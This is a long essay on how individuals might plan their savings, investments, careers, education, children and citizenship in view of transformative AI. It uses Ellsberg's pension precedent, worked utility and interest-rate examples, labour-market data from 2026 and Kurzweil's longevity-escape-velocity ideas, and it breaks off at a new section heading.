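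They had better information than almost anyone. Ellsberg had access to secret Air Force estimates of Soviet strength. He also learned, as he recounts in *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* (2009), that President Eisenhower had secretly authorized regional commanders to use nuclear weapons if they lost contact with Washington in a crisis, and that the link between Washington and Hawaii went down about once a day. In 1961, after he had turned down the pension, Ellsberg saw an official estimate that American war plans would kill 275 million people in the Soviet Union and China within hours and 325 million within six months. He concluded that any confidence that neither side would ever use its forces was ill-founded.

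The war didn't come. *A Hair Trigger away from Ending Life on Earth* (Wilson, 2018) reports that Ellsberg, in his late eighties, was still speaking in public in April 2018 and still worried about whether the planet could go another 70 years without nuclear war.

His story is good evidence that well-informed, sincere people can be far too sure that a catastrophe is close. He and his colleagues read the same intelligence and shared a dark view of the Soviet Union, so their agreement added little to the evidence. People inside AI companies, who also share information that outsiders can't see, could make the same mistake.

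The story doesn't show that the danger was small. The world would quite often survive a 30% risk of nuclear war, and people can use Ellsberg's pension as a cautionary tale only because it did survive. Mowshowitz thinks the two men's view was perhaps not so crazy, given the close calls of the Cold War.

But refusing the pension was a poor decision even if Ellsberg was quite pessimistic about surviving. At 5% a year, money set aside at 29 grows about five and a half times by 64. If a dollar was worth as much to him at either age, refusing made sense only if he thought he had less than about an 18% chance of living to collect the pension. Any contribution from RAND would have lowered that threshold.

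The precedent is also of little help in estimating how likely an AI catastrophe is. Nuclear war requires somebody to start it, and each year that leaders hold back is some evidence that they can keep doing so. Companies, however, are spending enormous sums to build superintelligence, so another year without it is less reassuring if they got closer in the meantime.

A similar bet on AI is still unresolved. Fox reported in 2011 that employees of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had no retirement savings plan, and he praised them for acting on their beliefs. An employee who was 30 then is 45 now. Nielsen mentions a more recent report that some AI researchers have taken up smoking to signal their belief that AI will cure cancer before they die of it. Such gestures may prove that someone is sincere, but they don't make the forecast more accurate or reduce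 the danger.

A pension would have been useful to Ellsberg, and he found better ways to act on his fear. By 2009 he had spent six years on nuclear command and war planning for the government and another 34 on research and activism, largely about nuclear policy.

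## Should you save, spend or invest?

Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is making much the same bet as Ellsberg did. He still has the retirement account he opened as an engineer at Google, but he has paid nothing into it for about a decade (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*). He thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left.

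Levin gives similar advice for a more optimistic reason. He thinks that people in their thirties or younger would usually do better to spend a dollar today than to save it until after 2050. He expects most goods to become so cheap that people will run short of time before money, as billionaires already do. He also expects governments to limit what money can buy, perhaps by banning private ownership of Old Masters.

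Todd recommends building up savings, because wages may collapse while capital earns very high returns. He expects a huge investment boom as companies build factories and robots that AI can use. Capital would be scarce during the boom, so money saved now might grow a hundredfold. It might also buy things nobody can buy today, such as extra decades of healthy life. He says that under Merton's portfolio problem, a standard economic model of lifetime saving, people should spend only about 1% or 2% more than usual, even with a generous allowance for the chance that money becomes useless.

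Annapurna (November 2026) asked readers of the forum LessWrong, many of whom expect superintelligence soon, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* Neither of the first two people to reply favoured stopping. One had become more careful with money, and pointed out that an 80% chance of dying within two years leaves a 20% chance of having your whole life ahead of you.

### A worked example

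Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much. They call this log utility. Saving a dollar then costs you 1 ÷ (what you spend now), and in each possible future it gains you the return on that dollar ÷ (what you spend then). So you should save the next dollar if

sum over futures of [probability × return × (present consumption ÷ future consumption)] > 1

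In this example, someone who spends $40,000 a year sees four possible futures. The return is the number of dollars they get back for each dollar saved, after inflation. All the inputs are invented.

| Future | Probability | Return | Yearly consumption | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.50 | 2 | $40,000 | 1.00 |
| Wages lost but capital pays | 0.25 | 10 | $20,000 | 5.00 |
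| Shared abundance | 0.15 | 10 | $400,000 | 0.15 |
| Money useless | 0.10 | None | Makes no difference | 0 |

The sum is 6.15, so the next dollar is well worth saving. The future where wages disappear accounts for 5 of the 6.15, because savings grow most there and the saver needs them most. Abundance has the same return but adds little, because a person who spends $400,000 a year hardly notices a few more dollars.

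If the saver decides that wages won't disappear and moves that 0.25 to the future where money is useless, the sum falls to 1.15. If the saver also cuts the ordinary future from 0.5 to 0.3 and adds the difference to the future where money is useless, the sum falls to 0.75, and spending becomes the better choice.

The formula applies only to the next dollar saved. As people save more, they have less to spend now and more to spend later, so the sum falls. They should stop saving when it reaches 1. Treating the present and the future as one year each gives a rough idea of how much to save.

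| Saver's beliefs | Sum for the next dollar | Best change from today's spending |
|---|---|---|
| The original four futures | 6.15 | Save about $12,000 more |
| Wages won't disappear | 1.15 | Save about $2,000 more |
| The same, and money is probably useless | 0.75 | Spend about $4,000 more |

Even the most pessimistic of these savers would go back to saving if their beliefs shifted slightly. Each percentage point of probability moved from the future where money is useless to the one with lost wages adds 0.2 to the sum, so moving 1.25 points raises it from 0.75 to 1. I think this is the best argument for Todd's side. Saving against a wage collapse can make sense even if you think one is unlikely, but only if you believe your savings would survive it and grow.

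Savings may still be useful in a world transformed by AI, and in the example that is the future that matters most. Scaling retirement saving by the chance that AI won't have transformed the world by then, so that a 50% chance would halve it, leaves that future out because it treats savings as useless in every transformed world.

Soares said on the podcast where he discussed his pension that he is "not really an AI job apocalypse guy", so he may give that future almost no weight. Even then, a 50% risk of extinction wouldn't justify saving nothing. Suppose a dollar saved now doubles by retirement, and someone who now spends $40,000 a year would have $20,000 a year to live on without savings. Saving makes sense if that person has more than a 25% chance of living to retirement. Soares may put his own chances lower than that, since he was talking only about the next ten years, or he may have other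 money to live on.

### The fear of a permanent underclass

Many people in Silicon Valley now worry about losing their wages. They talk about having a few years left to escape the "permanent underclass", those who will own little when human labour loses its value and will never be able to catch up.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* gives an economic argument for the first half of that fear. It applies the Cobb-Douglas formula, which Kwa used for research, to a whole country's output:

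Y = A × L^a × K^b

Here L is labour, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and A is the level of technology. The exponents a and b are positive and add up to 1 or less. In a competitive market, the wage is what one more worker adds to output:

wage = a × A × L^(a − 1) × K^b

If AI can do any job, each AI worker counts as labour. If a is 0.6, b is 0.4 and AI multiplies the supply of labour by 100 while nothing else changes, the wage falls by 84%. If companies also build 100 times as much capital, the wage returns to its original level. But some resources, such as land, are hard to expand, which makes the exponents add up to less than 1. If b is 0.3 instead, the wage falls by 37% even with 100 times as much capital. Better technology raises wages, so the result depends on whether A grows fast enough. The article doesn't predict that people would starve, and people could live on something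 other than wages.

Scott Alexander wrote a reply to the second half of the fear, Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He addressed it to well-off people who worry that only future oligarchs will have a good life. His joke was that in the worst case some AI billionaire's charity would leave you owning a moon. After complaints about the tone, he set out the argument more plainly in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*:

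1. If AI doesn't transform the economy, human labour keeps its value and no such underclass appears.
2. If it does, the economy might grow 100-fold, as it did after the Industrial Revolution. Someone with $25,000 in shares would then have $2.5 million.
3. People without savings would be as well off as today if charity and government redistributed 1% of the new wealth. In the US, governments already redistribute about 25% of income and charities about 2%.
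4. Some people will lose their jobs before the economy has grown that much. They may have a very bad time, and savings would help them through it.

Alexander concludes that people should avoid being very poor when the singularity comes, but that turning a six-figure fortune into an eight-figure one first would gain them little except pride. He also argues that people don't have to join an AI company to be safe, because the advantage its employees have is mainly their shares, and anyone can buy shares in Google.

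The second step assumes that an ordinary investor's shares keep pace with the economy. If most of the growth goes to new companies that the public can't invest in, the $25,000 might become $250,000 instead. That is still a lot of money unless housing prices have risen with the economy. The third step works only if the 1% reaches everyone, including people in countries with no AI companies to tax.

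Readers of Astral Codex Ten raised the more basic problem that people whose labour is worthless can't bargain by refusing to work, as workers can today. Their income would depend entirely on politics and law, and a government could halve the payments to people whose opinions it disliked. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* argues that wealth, whether property or shares in Anthropic, wouldn't protect anyone either, and that billionaires would lose their position along with everyone else.

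One reader used the same doubt to argue against rushing to get rich. Voters can give themselves an income if today's political order survives, and if it collapses, there is little reason to expect anyone to respect your property. Levin makes a similar argument to people who hope their index funds will get them a share of the galaxy. For that to happen, power would have to be concentrated enough to shut out billions of people, but not so concentrated that the largest owners could take everything from the small ones. He doubts it would matter whether someone entered that world with $100,000 or, by skipping a family trip to Italy, with $107,500.

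Alexander uses the phrase "tiny shoreline" for the range of futures in which a few oligarchs capture nearly everything. I think that range is wider, because many societies have protected the property of the rich and done little for the poor. But that doesn't justify a frantic effort to become rich. Under log utility, going from $20,000 a year to $40,000 is worth as much as going from $2 million to $4 million, so most of the protection comes from the first few years' worth of savings.

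### Do markets expect an explosion?

If investors thought an intelligence explosion was close, they would probably change how much they save, and long-term interest rates should move. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that rates should rise whether investors are hopeful or afraid. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Borrowers then have to offer more interest to attract the savings that remain. In the simplest model,

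real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly risk of extinction + (expected growth ÷ σ)

where σ measures how willing people are to shift their spending from one year to another. If σ is 1 and impatience adds 1%, growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, a common threshold for "explosive" growth, gives 31%. A 5% yearly risk of extinction adds another 5 points.

Using forecasts from 89 countries, Chow and colleagues found that real interest rates rose by about half a percentage point, on average, for each extra point of growth that forecasters expected. At that rate, even a one in ten chance of 30% growth would add roughly 1.5 points to long-term rates. But the relationship was weak, with expected growth explaining between 1% and 27% of the differences in rates, and none of the growth forecasts came close to 30%.

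There is better evidence that people save less when they expect to die sooner. People in Malawi saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives. In a study of Huntington's disease, which shortens life expectancy to about 60, people who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. The evidence from the Cold War is weaker. In a comparison of 19 countries in the 1980s, people tended to save less where they were more afraid of nuclear war, but Chow and colleagues also list studies that suggest the opposite.

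When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in a forum post, 30- to 50-year interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it. Anyone who believes markets are underestimating it can try to profit, but may have to wait a long time for other investors to agree.

A third possibility is that the model is wrong. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" covers different things. People would have little reason to save for growth that only meant more of what they already buy, but they might save more if it brought something new that they badly want, such as life extension, which is Todd's example. The extra saving would push interest rates down.

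Competition between savers could have the opposite effect. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that AI takes over all human work and that each household's share of the AI workers depends on its wealth when this happens. Households therefore compete to build up wealth beforehand. They would lend only at a rate high enough to make up for the advantage of owning capital instead, so one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. This is a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which each household has good reason to save more, but if they all do, they give up spending without getting ahead of one another.

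That result depends on a fixed supply of AI labour, which makes one household's gain another's loss. It also assumes that everyone shares the same beliefs about when AI will arrive. In 2026 the same economist built a model in which investors differ, and reached almost the opposite conclusion. According to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in the new model rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls close to zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets rises from 6% to more than 20%.

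The most direct test is *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), which compared US government bond yields 15 trading days before and after major AI model releases by five companies in 2023 and 2024. The typical yield fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at most maturities, which is a lot for such a large market. For 30-year bonds, a fall this consistent would have occurred by chance about 4% of the time.

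In Andrews and Farboodi's simple model, the fall in yields means investors came to expect slower growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. The model can't distinguish extinction from a world of unlimited plenty, because money is worthless in both. But in Maresca's newer model, yields would fall if investors took AGI *more* seriously. The study also covers only 15 to 18 releases, and other news may have moved the bonds. GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, though dropping any single date made little difference to the results.

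Bond markets show no clear sign that investors expect an intelligence explosion, but economists don't agree on what such a sign would look like. I wouldn't save much more or less because of the bond market evidence.

### AI shares

Shares in AI companies seem like the obvious way to prepare for a future where wages fall and capital earns good returns. If you lose your job to AI, your shares in the companies that benefit should make up for some of the loss. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models shares as this kind of insurance. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, wrote the outline and had AI agents generate the paper, including the mathematics.

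In the main example, a singularity raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household ends up 25% poorer. AI stocks do well when this happens, so they act as insurance. With a 1% chance of such an event each year, investors will pay about twice as much for each dollar of dividends from AI companies as from other companies. A higher risk of extinction narrows the gap, because investors who die can't benefit from the insurance.

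This insurance costs money. If demand for it has already made AI shares expensive, people who buy them now should expect lower returns in futures without a singularity. The insurance is also incomplete, because founders and early investors hold much of the most valuable stock. That is changing, as Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. A translator whose work AI could take over has a better reason to buy AI shares than an engineer at an AI company, who would lose both salary and savings if the industry crashed.

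Chow and colleagues explain why AI shares might disappoint even if AI transforms the economy. The winner might be a company that isn't on the stock market. Companies might promise to give away profits above a certain level, or a government might nationalize the winner to share the benefits. Rapid growth could even lower share prices. If dividends grow at a steady rate, a share is worth

yearly dividend ÷ (interest rate − growth rate)

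where the interest rate is the return investors require. At 5% interest and 2% growth, a share is worth 33 times its dividend. If growth rises to 3% and interest to 6.5%, it is worth only 29 times. If interest rises to just 5.5%, it is worth 40 times.

Expropriation matters less to a small saver than it might seem. In the worked example, a 50% chance of losing everything in the scenario where wages are lost cuts the sum from 6.15 to 3.65, which still strongly favours saving. If the government took the shares to give everyone an income, the saver would also need them less. The saver would be worse off if the government kept the proceeds.

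A crash is a more familiar danger, and investors can lose money in one even if they are right about the technology. The Nasdaq index, which is weighted towards technology companies, fell by almost 80% between 2000 and 2002 and took until 2015 to regain its peak. The internet transformed the economy in that time, but investors who bought near the peak and had to sell in 2002 still lost most of their money.

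Alexander recommends against putting 75% of your money into Google, even though many of its employees do something similar by keeping the shares they receive. A fund that owns the whole market already holds a lot of AI companies and would also own many of the unexpected winners, including companies that buy successful start-ups. A good guess about the winner would earn more than the fund, but most people have no special ability to make one.

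### Land and long fixed-rate debt

AI can't make more land, so some people expect land prices to soar. Todd treats rural and city land as separate markets. The value of rural land might come to depend on how much sunlight it gets, since solar panels could power robots and data centres. Land in the middle of a beautiful city would be a luxury, and rich people with plenty of free time might want it even more than they do now.

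Chow and colleagues agree that land could become far more valuable if AI replaces labour but not land. They call this highly uncertain, and point out that higher interest rates would push land prices down. A plot that brings in a constant rent is worth about 33 years' rent if interest is 3%. At 10%, the bottom of the range in Maresca's first model, it is worth ten years' rent, so rents would have to more than triple to keep the price the same. Land is also hard to sell quickly and can't be moved to escape a tax. I find the case for owning a home stronger than the case for speculating in land, because a homeowner is protected if rents soar and has somewhere to live either way.

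Todd also suggests taking on long-term debt at a fixed rate. A $200,000 loan over 30 years at 5% costs about $13,000 a year. If an AI boom then pushed interest rates to 15%, those payments would be worth only about $85,000 at the new rate. The lender would have lost more than half the value of the loan, and you could earn far more on your savings than you pay on your debt.

However, the boom may not push interest rates up. In Maresca's second model they fall towards zero, and a borrower who had locked in 5% would be worse off than one who had waited. Falling prices would also hurt borrowers, because their payments would stay the same while each dollar became harder to earn. According to Blockworks, the central banker Kevin Warsh expects AI to be "structurally disinflationary", meaning it would hold prices down for a long time.

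Timing is the greatest danger for an ordinary borrower. Someone who loses a job in 2028 still owes $13,000 a year, and a boom in 2031 comes too late if the bank has already taken the house. Borrowing to buy shares is riskier still, since many lenders can demand their money back when prices fall. A fixed-rate mortgage that you could pay for two or three years without a salary avoids most of this problem, but it requires a large cash reserve, which will earn much less than shares if the boom comes before a job loss.

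## What happens to plans for work, study and family?

A young person's future wages are usually worth far more than their savings, and a career is much harder to rearrange than a portfolio. An investor can move half their money into another fund in an afternoon, but a student can't exchange part of a law degree for part of an apprenticeship.

### Todd's three scenarios

In an interview with 80,000 Hours in May 2026, Todd described three futures to consider when choosing a career. In the first, as the staff of the AI companies expect, AI takes over AI research within a couple of years and AGI follows between about 2028 and 2030. In the second, the staff have underestimated the bottlenecks, and AI takes over the research in the early 2030s. In the third, today's methods stop producing gains and more computing power becomes too expensive, so progress stalls, perhaps for several decades.

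Todd was mainly discussing how to do the most good, and his advice depends on how far along you are in your career. He thinks students should usually plan for the second scenario and build up skills and contacts, even though they might be too late. A student starting college now might not have graduated by 2029, but after ten years of working their way up in government, they might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much. Some people think everyone should plan for the first scenario instead, because the world would be least prepared and each person's help would count for most. Todd thinks a senior official can concentrate on that one, having less to gain from waiting.

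As an invented example, suppose there is a 40% chance that AGI arrives within ten years, and that anyone still preparing when it does achieves nothing. A student whose influence would grow tenfold with preparation can expect 10 × 0.6 = 6 units of influence from waiting, against 1 from acting now. An official whose influence would grow by only half can expect 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 from waiting, and should act now. Even if help were worth ten times as much when AGI comes early, the student would do better to wait, because acting now would be worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6, which is less than 6.

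Todd is less sure that people should look for work that will be safe from AI in forty years. By then, he expects either a catastrophe or a society so rich that job security hardly matters. He overlooks his own third scenario, in which a graduate might have to earn a living for most of those forty years.

### Which skills gain value, and for how long?

Todd says that the number of radiologists has gone up and that they earn around $500,000 a year in the US, despite years of predictions that AI would put them out of work because it is good at reading images. They spend only about a third of their time analysing images. If AI made that part two and a half times as fast, a radiologist could handle 25% more patients, but would still have to talk to them and to other hospital staff.

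Qureshi, who interviewed Todd, asked why an employer wouldn't lay people off and get the same work done for less. Todd answered that companies want profit, and more productive staff can bring in more of it. A marketer who costs $50,000 and brings in $30,000 isn't worth hiring, but if AI raises the amount brought in to $60,000, the company might hire several. The outcome depends on how much more customers will buy when the price falls. People need their accounts done only once a year, however cheap it gets, but many would take more holidays if the price fell.

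Todd looks for skills with four features: AI struggles to do the last part of the job, the skill becomes more useful as AI improves, people would buy much more of what it produces, and other workers can't learn it quickly. AI would struggle to fully replace waiters at expensive restaurants, since diners may want a human, but other workers can learn the job fairly quickly. Electricians who work on data centres in Virginia are hard for both AI and other workers to replace, and their wages have already risen.

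Todd still advises against telling a student who could become a consultant to retrain as a plumber, because consultants earn so much more today. Suppose a $90,000 office salary falls by 5% a year while a plumber's $60,000 rises by 3%. The plumber earns more after five years, but takes about twelve to catch up in total earnings, even without counting the time spent training. Todd suggests that such a student look for office work that involves managing people or dealing with messy problems. He thinks AI has strengthened the case for a trade mainly for people who were already undecided.

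The gains from partial automation can also end. Cash machines roughly halved the number of tellers a bank branch needed. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened many more of them, and the total number of tellers rose for another twenty years. Then customers began banking on their phones, and teller numbers fell.

Todd describes an Epoch AI model in which something similar happens to everyone. AI goes from doing 10% of tasks in 2026 to all of them in the early 2030s. Wages rise tenfold, keep rising while the technology spreads, and then crash. If automation stops at 99%, they never crash. As long as the last 1% of tasks needs a person, nothing gets finished without one, and an hour of that person's work completes a hundred times as much as before. Once a machine can do the last 1% for $2 an hour, employers don't have to pay a person more than that.

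People might keep that 1% because customers may prefer a human, for example as a nanny or artist. Todd calls the idea very controversial and doesn't know whether it's right. He points out that AI might make so much better use of scarce energy that human wages would fall anyway.

### The job market at the end of 2026

So far AI has caused few layoffs. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that US companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. American employers laid off 1.6 million people in September alone, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026), so AI's share is about 0.3%. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted a record 38,579 announced cuts that employers blamed on AI in May, but only 1,265 in October.

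These counts leave out jobs that companies never advertise and workers they don't replace. In June, Goldman used modelling to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects, roughly twice the average from the layoff count. The bank described the effects in August as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", but warned in a late October memo that they had spread from technology to finance, telecoms and administration, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*.

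The damage shows up mainly in hiring, so recent graduates have more reason to worry about getting a first job than about losing one. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Stanford study from August, which found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs highly exposed to AI was about 19% below where it would otherwise have been. Older workers have more reason to worry about losing the job they have. Those aged 35 and over suffer most when they lose a job and take about five weeks longer to find another, according to *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

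Goldman expects AI to disrupt few jobs for one more year. One of its economists estimates that AI could eventually displace up to 9% of workers, mostly during economic slowdowns. Routine jobs such as clerical work disappeared in bursts during past recessions and didn't come back. If AI follows that pattern, we can't infer much about the next recession from low layoffs in a healthy economy.

Sceptics argue that AI doesn't replace people as easily as technologists assume. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says people spend less time doing the work themselves and more time checking what AI has done. The political writer Richard Hanania adds that managers keep staff for reasons unrelated to output, such as having someone to share the blame. Amodei said in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years, but Hanania sees barely any sign of progress towards that level.

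The 2026 figures fit both the sceptics' view and Todd's account of partial automation, and they don't rule out a sudden change. Todd says the length of task AI can do has been growing perhaps eightfold a year. If the share of a job AI can do grew that fast, it would go from 0.5% to 4%, then 32%, and reach 100% in the fourth year. Hardly anything would show up in the statistics for the first two years.

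### Should a student leave early?

Alice Blair, who enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2023, left because she was "concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI", she told Forbes in a report quoted by Futurism's *AGI In the Sky*. She went to work with the Center for AI Safety. The blog post *No Fate But What We Make* says Adam Kaufman left his physics and computer science course at Harvard for Redwood Research, which works on preventing deceptive behaviour by AI. *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* repeats an argument by the Harvard alumnus Nikola Jurković that if AI is going to automate your career by the end of the decade, each year at college is a year lost from a short career.

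We can test Jurković's argument with a simple invented example that ignores tax, interest and pay rises. A student has two years left and pays $20,000 a year in fees. The student could leave now for a job paying $45,000 a year, or finish and start one paying $70,000 two years later.

| When wages disappear | Total if the student leaves | Total if the student finishes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
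| In 3 years | $135,000 | $30,000 | Leaving wins by $105,000 |
| In 15 years | $675,000 | $870,000 | Finishing wins by $195,000 |
| Never, with 40 years until retirement | $1.8 million | $2.62 million | Finishing wins by $820,000 |

A student who finishes a degree loses little if the explosion comes soon and gains a lot if it never comes. A student who thinks it will come either in three years or never should leave only if they are about 89% sure of three years. If the alternative is fifteen years rather than never, the threshold falls to 65%. Very few of the forecasters in the earlier sections are that confident. But the degree might lose some of its value before the explosion. If AI cut the graduate's earnings advantage from $25,000 a year to $10,000, leaving and finishing would be worth the same if the explosion came in fifteen years.

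A year away costs much less than leaving for good ($25,000 in the last row of the table), if the university will hold the student's place. If AI has taken over AI research by the end of that year, the student can keep working instead of returning. Jo Jiao, whose post is discussed below, spent a year in Berkeley, where many AI safety researchers live, and then went back to finish a degree in Chicago.

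Blair and Kaufman both left to work on AI safety, and money probably wasn't their main consideration. The table also doesn't help someone who expects to die in three years, because they would have no use for savings. They would have to decide whether university is a good way to spend those years, as it is for many students.

Long training is harder to justify. In the US, it takes at least eleven years from starting college to practise medicine independently. A student who starts now would have about four years as a fully qualified doctor in the fifteen-year case and none in the three-year case. Todd suggests AI could let nurses do work that now requires a doctor, which would make their shorter training more valuable. For an eighteen-year-old who would be happy in either job, that is a reason to choose nursing. I don't think it is enough to put off someone who has always wanted to be a doctor,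 because the third scenario could last for their whole career.

### Children

In *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*, Levin argues against rushing into having children. He says many women settle for the wrong partner because they fear becoming infertile, and he expects that in the 2030s having a baby in your forties will be about as routine as having one in your thirties is today.

The advice not to settle for the wrong partner is sensible with or without AGI. The medical prediction is much riskier to rely on. Even Amodei, who is optimistic, expects the great medical advances in the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives. A woman who is 34 now will be between 43 and 48 when that period ends if powerful AI arrives in 2030, and between 48 and 53 if it arrives in 2035. New fertility treatments also need trials, and doctors must follow the babies for years to find out whether they are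 healthy.

Mowshowitz's 2023 guide gives the opposite advice, as part of his case for living a normal life. People who agree with him about the danger may still feel it would be wrong to have a child who might die young. Whether they are right depends partly on whether a short, happy life is better than no life, and forecasting can't settle that question.

For people who already want children and have found the right partner, I think Mowshowitz is right. If the world ends in 2032, they will have had some years with their child. If it becomes rich, the child will benefit. If little changes, they will have avoided waiting too long, the one mistake here that money may not be able to correct. Freezing eggs is a compromise for a woman who hasn't met the right person, but it doesn't guarantee a baby.

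### Immigration and citizenship

Immigration has a deadline too, though a less predictable one, so Todd would start early on becoming a citizen of a country likely to share the wealth from AI. Another reason to hurry is that work visas usually depend on an employer, so an immigrant who loses a job to AI could also lose the right to stay.

An American passport would help only if the US could tax the companies that profit from AI, Congress shared out the money, and the payments went to citizens rather than to all residents. A reader of Levin's guide worries that people outside the US would get a much smaller basic income because their countries have no major AI companies to tax.

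With enough growth, charity might make even people outside the United States well off. If American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to people abroad, that wealth would have to double about sixteen times for the gift to reach $500,000 per person on Earth, which would take sixteen years in an economy that doubled every year. Citizenship would matter most before then, when many people might have lost their wages and the gifts would still be small.

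I would treat this as a reason to speed up a move you already want to make. Someone with a job offer in California, or a grandparent whose nationality they can claim, may be able to get the benefit without giving up much. Someone who would have to leave elderly parents behind would sacrifice far more for the same uncertain benefit. Anyone planning to move soon also has a good reason to rent, though *How I'm preparing for AGI and ASI* goes further, recommending never buying a home, on the theory that AGI will soon give people more freedom over where they live.

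### Living with the expectation

After METR published its findings about Anthropic on 5 November 2026, some people posted that the results had made them feel physically ill, as Tadepalli reports. Tadepalli thinks people were changing their minds too quickly. Mowshowitz found the situation "rather grim" but wasn't surprised, because he had made most of his own adjustment earlier. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance that misaligned AI would stop people living normally within a year at "maybe 20%", according to wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*

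Some people who expect enormous change do not despair. *Elegy for What's Left of the Normal* (Jiao, 2026) describes "mourning the normal that hasn't ended yet" and compares it to the last weeks with friends before moving abroad, when you start to notice all the little jokes you share. An archaeologist showed Jiao's class a scholar's notebook from a century ago and joked that she hoped her own would be on display in another hundred years. Jiao's first thought was that the profession would be gone by then, and the second was admiration for how much the archaeologist knew.

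Journalists often ask Yudkowsky how he copes with the end of the world. He usually answers that he has "a great distaste for drama" and remembers that it isn't about him. In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (Yudkowsky, 2025), he says that going mad when the world is ending is a cliché, and that he chooses not to do it. He doubts that his methods will work for many other people. Todd's method is easier to copy. He feels less stressed when he has worked out how he can help and is doing his best.

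Another approach is to decide in advance when to worry less. Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, proposes that people seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 arrives and the situation feels much as it did in mid-2025. Valentine suspects that the catastrophe will always seem imminent. He compares the proposal to a stop-loss order, which sells a share automatically once it falls to a set price.

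It is hard to decide what counts as "basically the same". METR estimates that Anthropic's models have since begun to improve about twice as fast, yet most people go to work and school much as they did in 2025. A student on leave or a couple putting off children could use the same idea with a clearer test, such as whether AI can do research without human direction by a certain date.

These stories are all about people who follow AI closely, so they don't show how the public feels. At a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, wennerberg asked why campaigners against data centres had so little to do with those who fear extinction, and the audience laughed.

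Surveys suggest that the public worries more about work. In August 2026, nearly one in three American college students told CNBC and SurveyMonkey that they were changing their career plans because of AI (Stillman, 2026, *Nearly 1 in 3 College Students Are Changing Careers Over AI*). One in seven American parents has cut back on saving for college because of fears about AI and jobs (Prior, 2026, *One In Seven American Parents Has Already Slashed College Savings*). Parents of a five-year-old who do this are betting on what a degree will be worth around 2040. Both surveys measure changes of plan, which may be calm and sensible, so they don't show how many people are suffering from anxiety about AI.

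## Can health measures, life extension or shelters help?

The oldest personal advice in this literature is to stay alive until the singularity arrives. Kurzweil and the physician Terry Grossman gave it in their 2004 book *Fantastic Voyage: Live Long Enough to Live Forever*. The idea is that today's medicine only has to keep you alive until better medicine arrives, which then has to keep you alive until something better still.

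### Kurzweil's bridges

Kurzweil and Grossman call the stages of this plan "bridges". The later dates below come from Kurzweil (2024), *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here’s how*.

| Bridge | What it consists of | When |
|---|---|---|
| First | Diet, exercise, supplements and medical checks | Now |
| Second | New drugs and other biotechnology, increasingly designed with AI | 2020s |
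| Third | Nanorobots in the blood that kill germs and do the work of failing organs | 2030s |
| Fourth | A digital backup of the mind | Mid-2040s |

Between the second and third bridges, Kurzweil expects the most diligent people to reach longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds at least one year of remaining life expectancy per year. Take someone who can expect to live another 30 years. Each year that passes uses up one of them, and medical progress gives back g years, so after t years

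remaining years = 30 − t + g × t

| Years from now | Medicine adds 0.3 a year | Medicine adds 1.1 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 23 | 31 |
| 20 | 16 | 32 |
| 40 | 2 | 34 |

At 0.3, the person dies after about 43 years, 13 years later than with no progress. At 0.9, just below the threshold, the person would still live for 300 years. At 1.1, the expected date of death keeps moving further away.

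The biologist Aubrey de Grey introduced the idea in 2004. *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) describes it in terms of the risk of dying, which rises by about 10% with each year of age at the ages when most people die. If medicine cut the risk at every age by about 10% a year, a person would be no more likely to die at 71 than at 70. This would not make people immortal, since someone whose risk stayed at 2% a year would have only about a 55% chance of surviving the next 30 years.

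*Want to live forever?* reports that Kurzweil said in 2024 that progress was already giving people back about four months of life for each year they lived, and would give back a full year by 2029, the point known as escape velocity. Ynetnews reports that Kurzweil, now 78, expects to reach that point around 2032, so the predicted wait has grown from five years in 2024 to six in 2026. The science writer Adam Becker notes that an earlier prediction also failed. In 2009, Kurzweil claimed that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty.

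### What the data support

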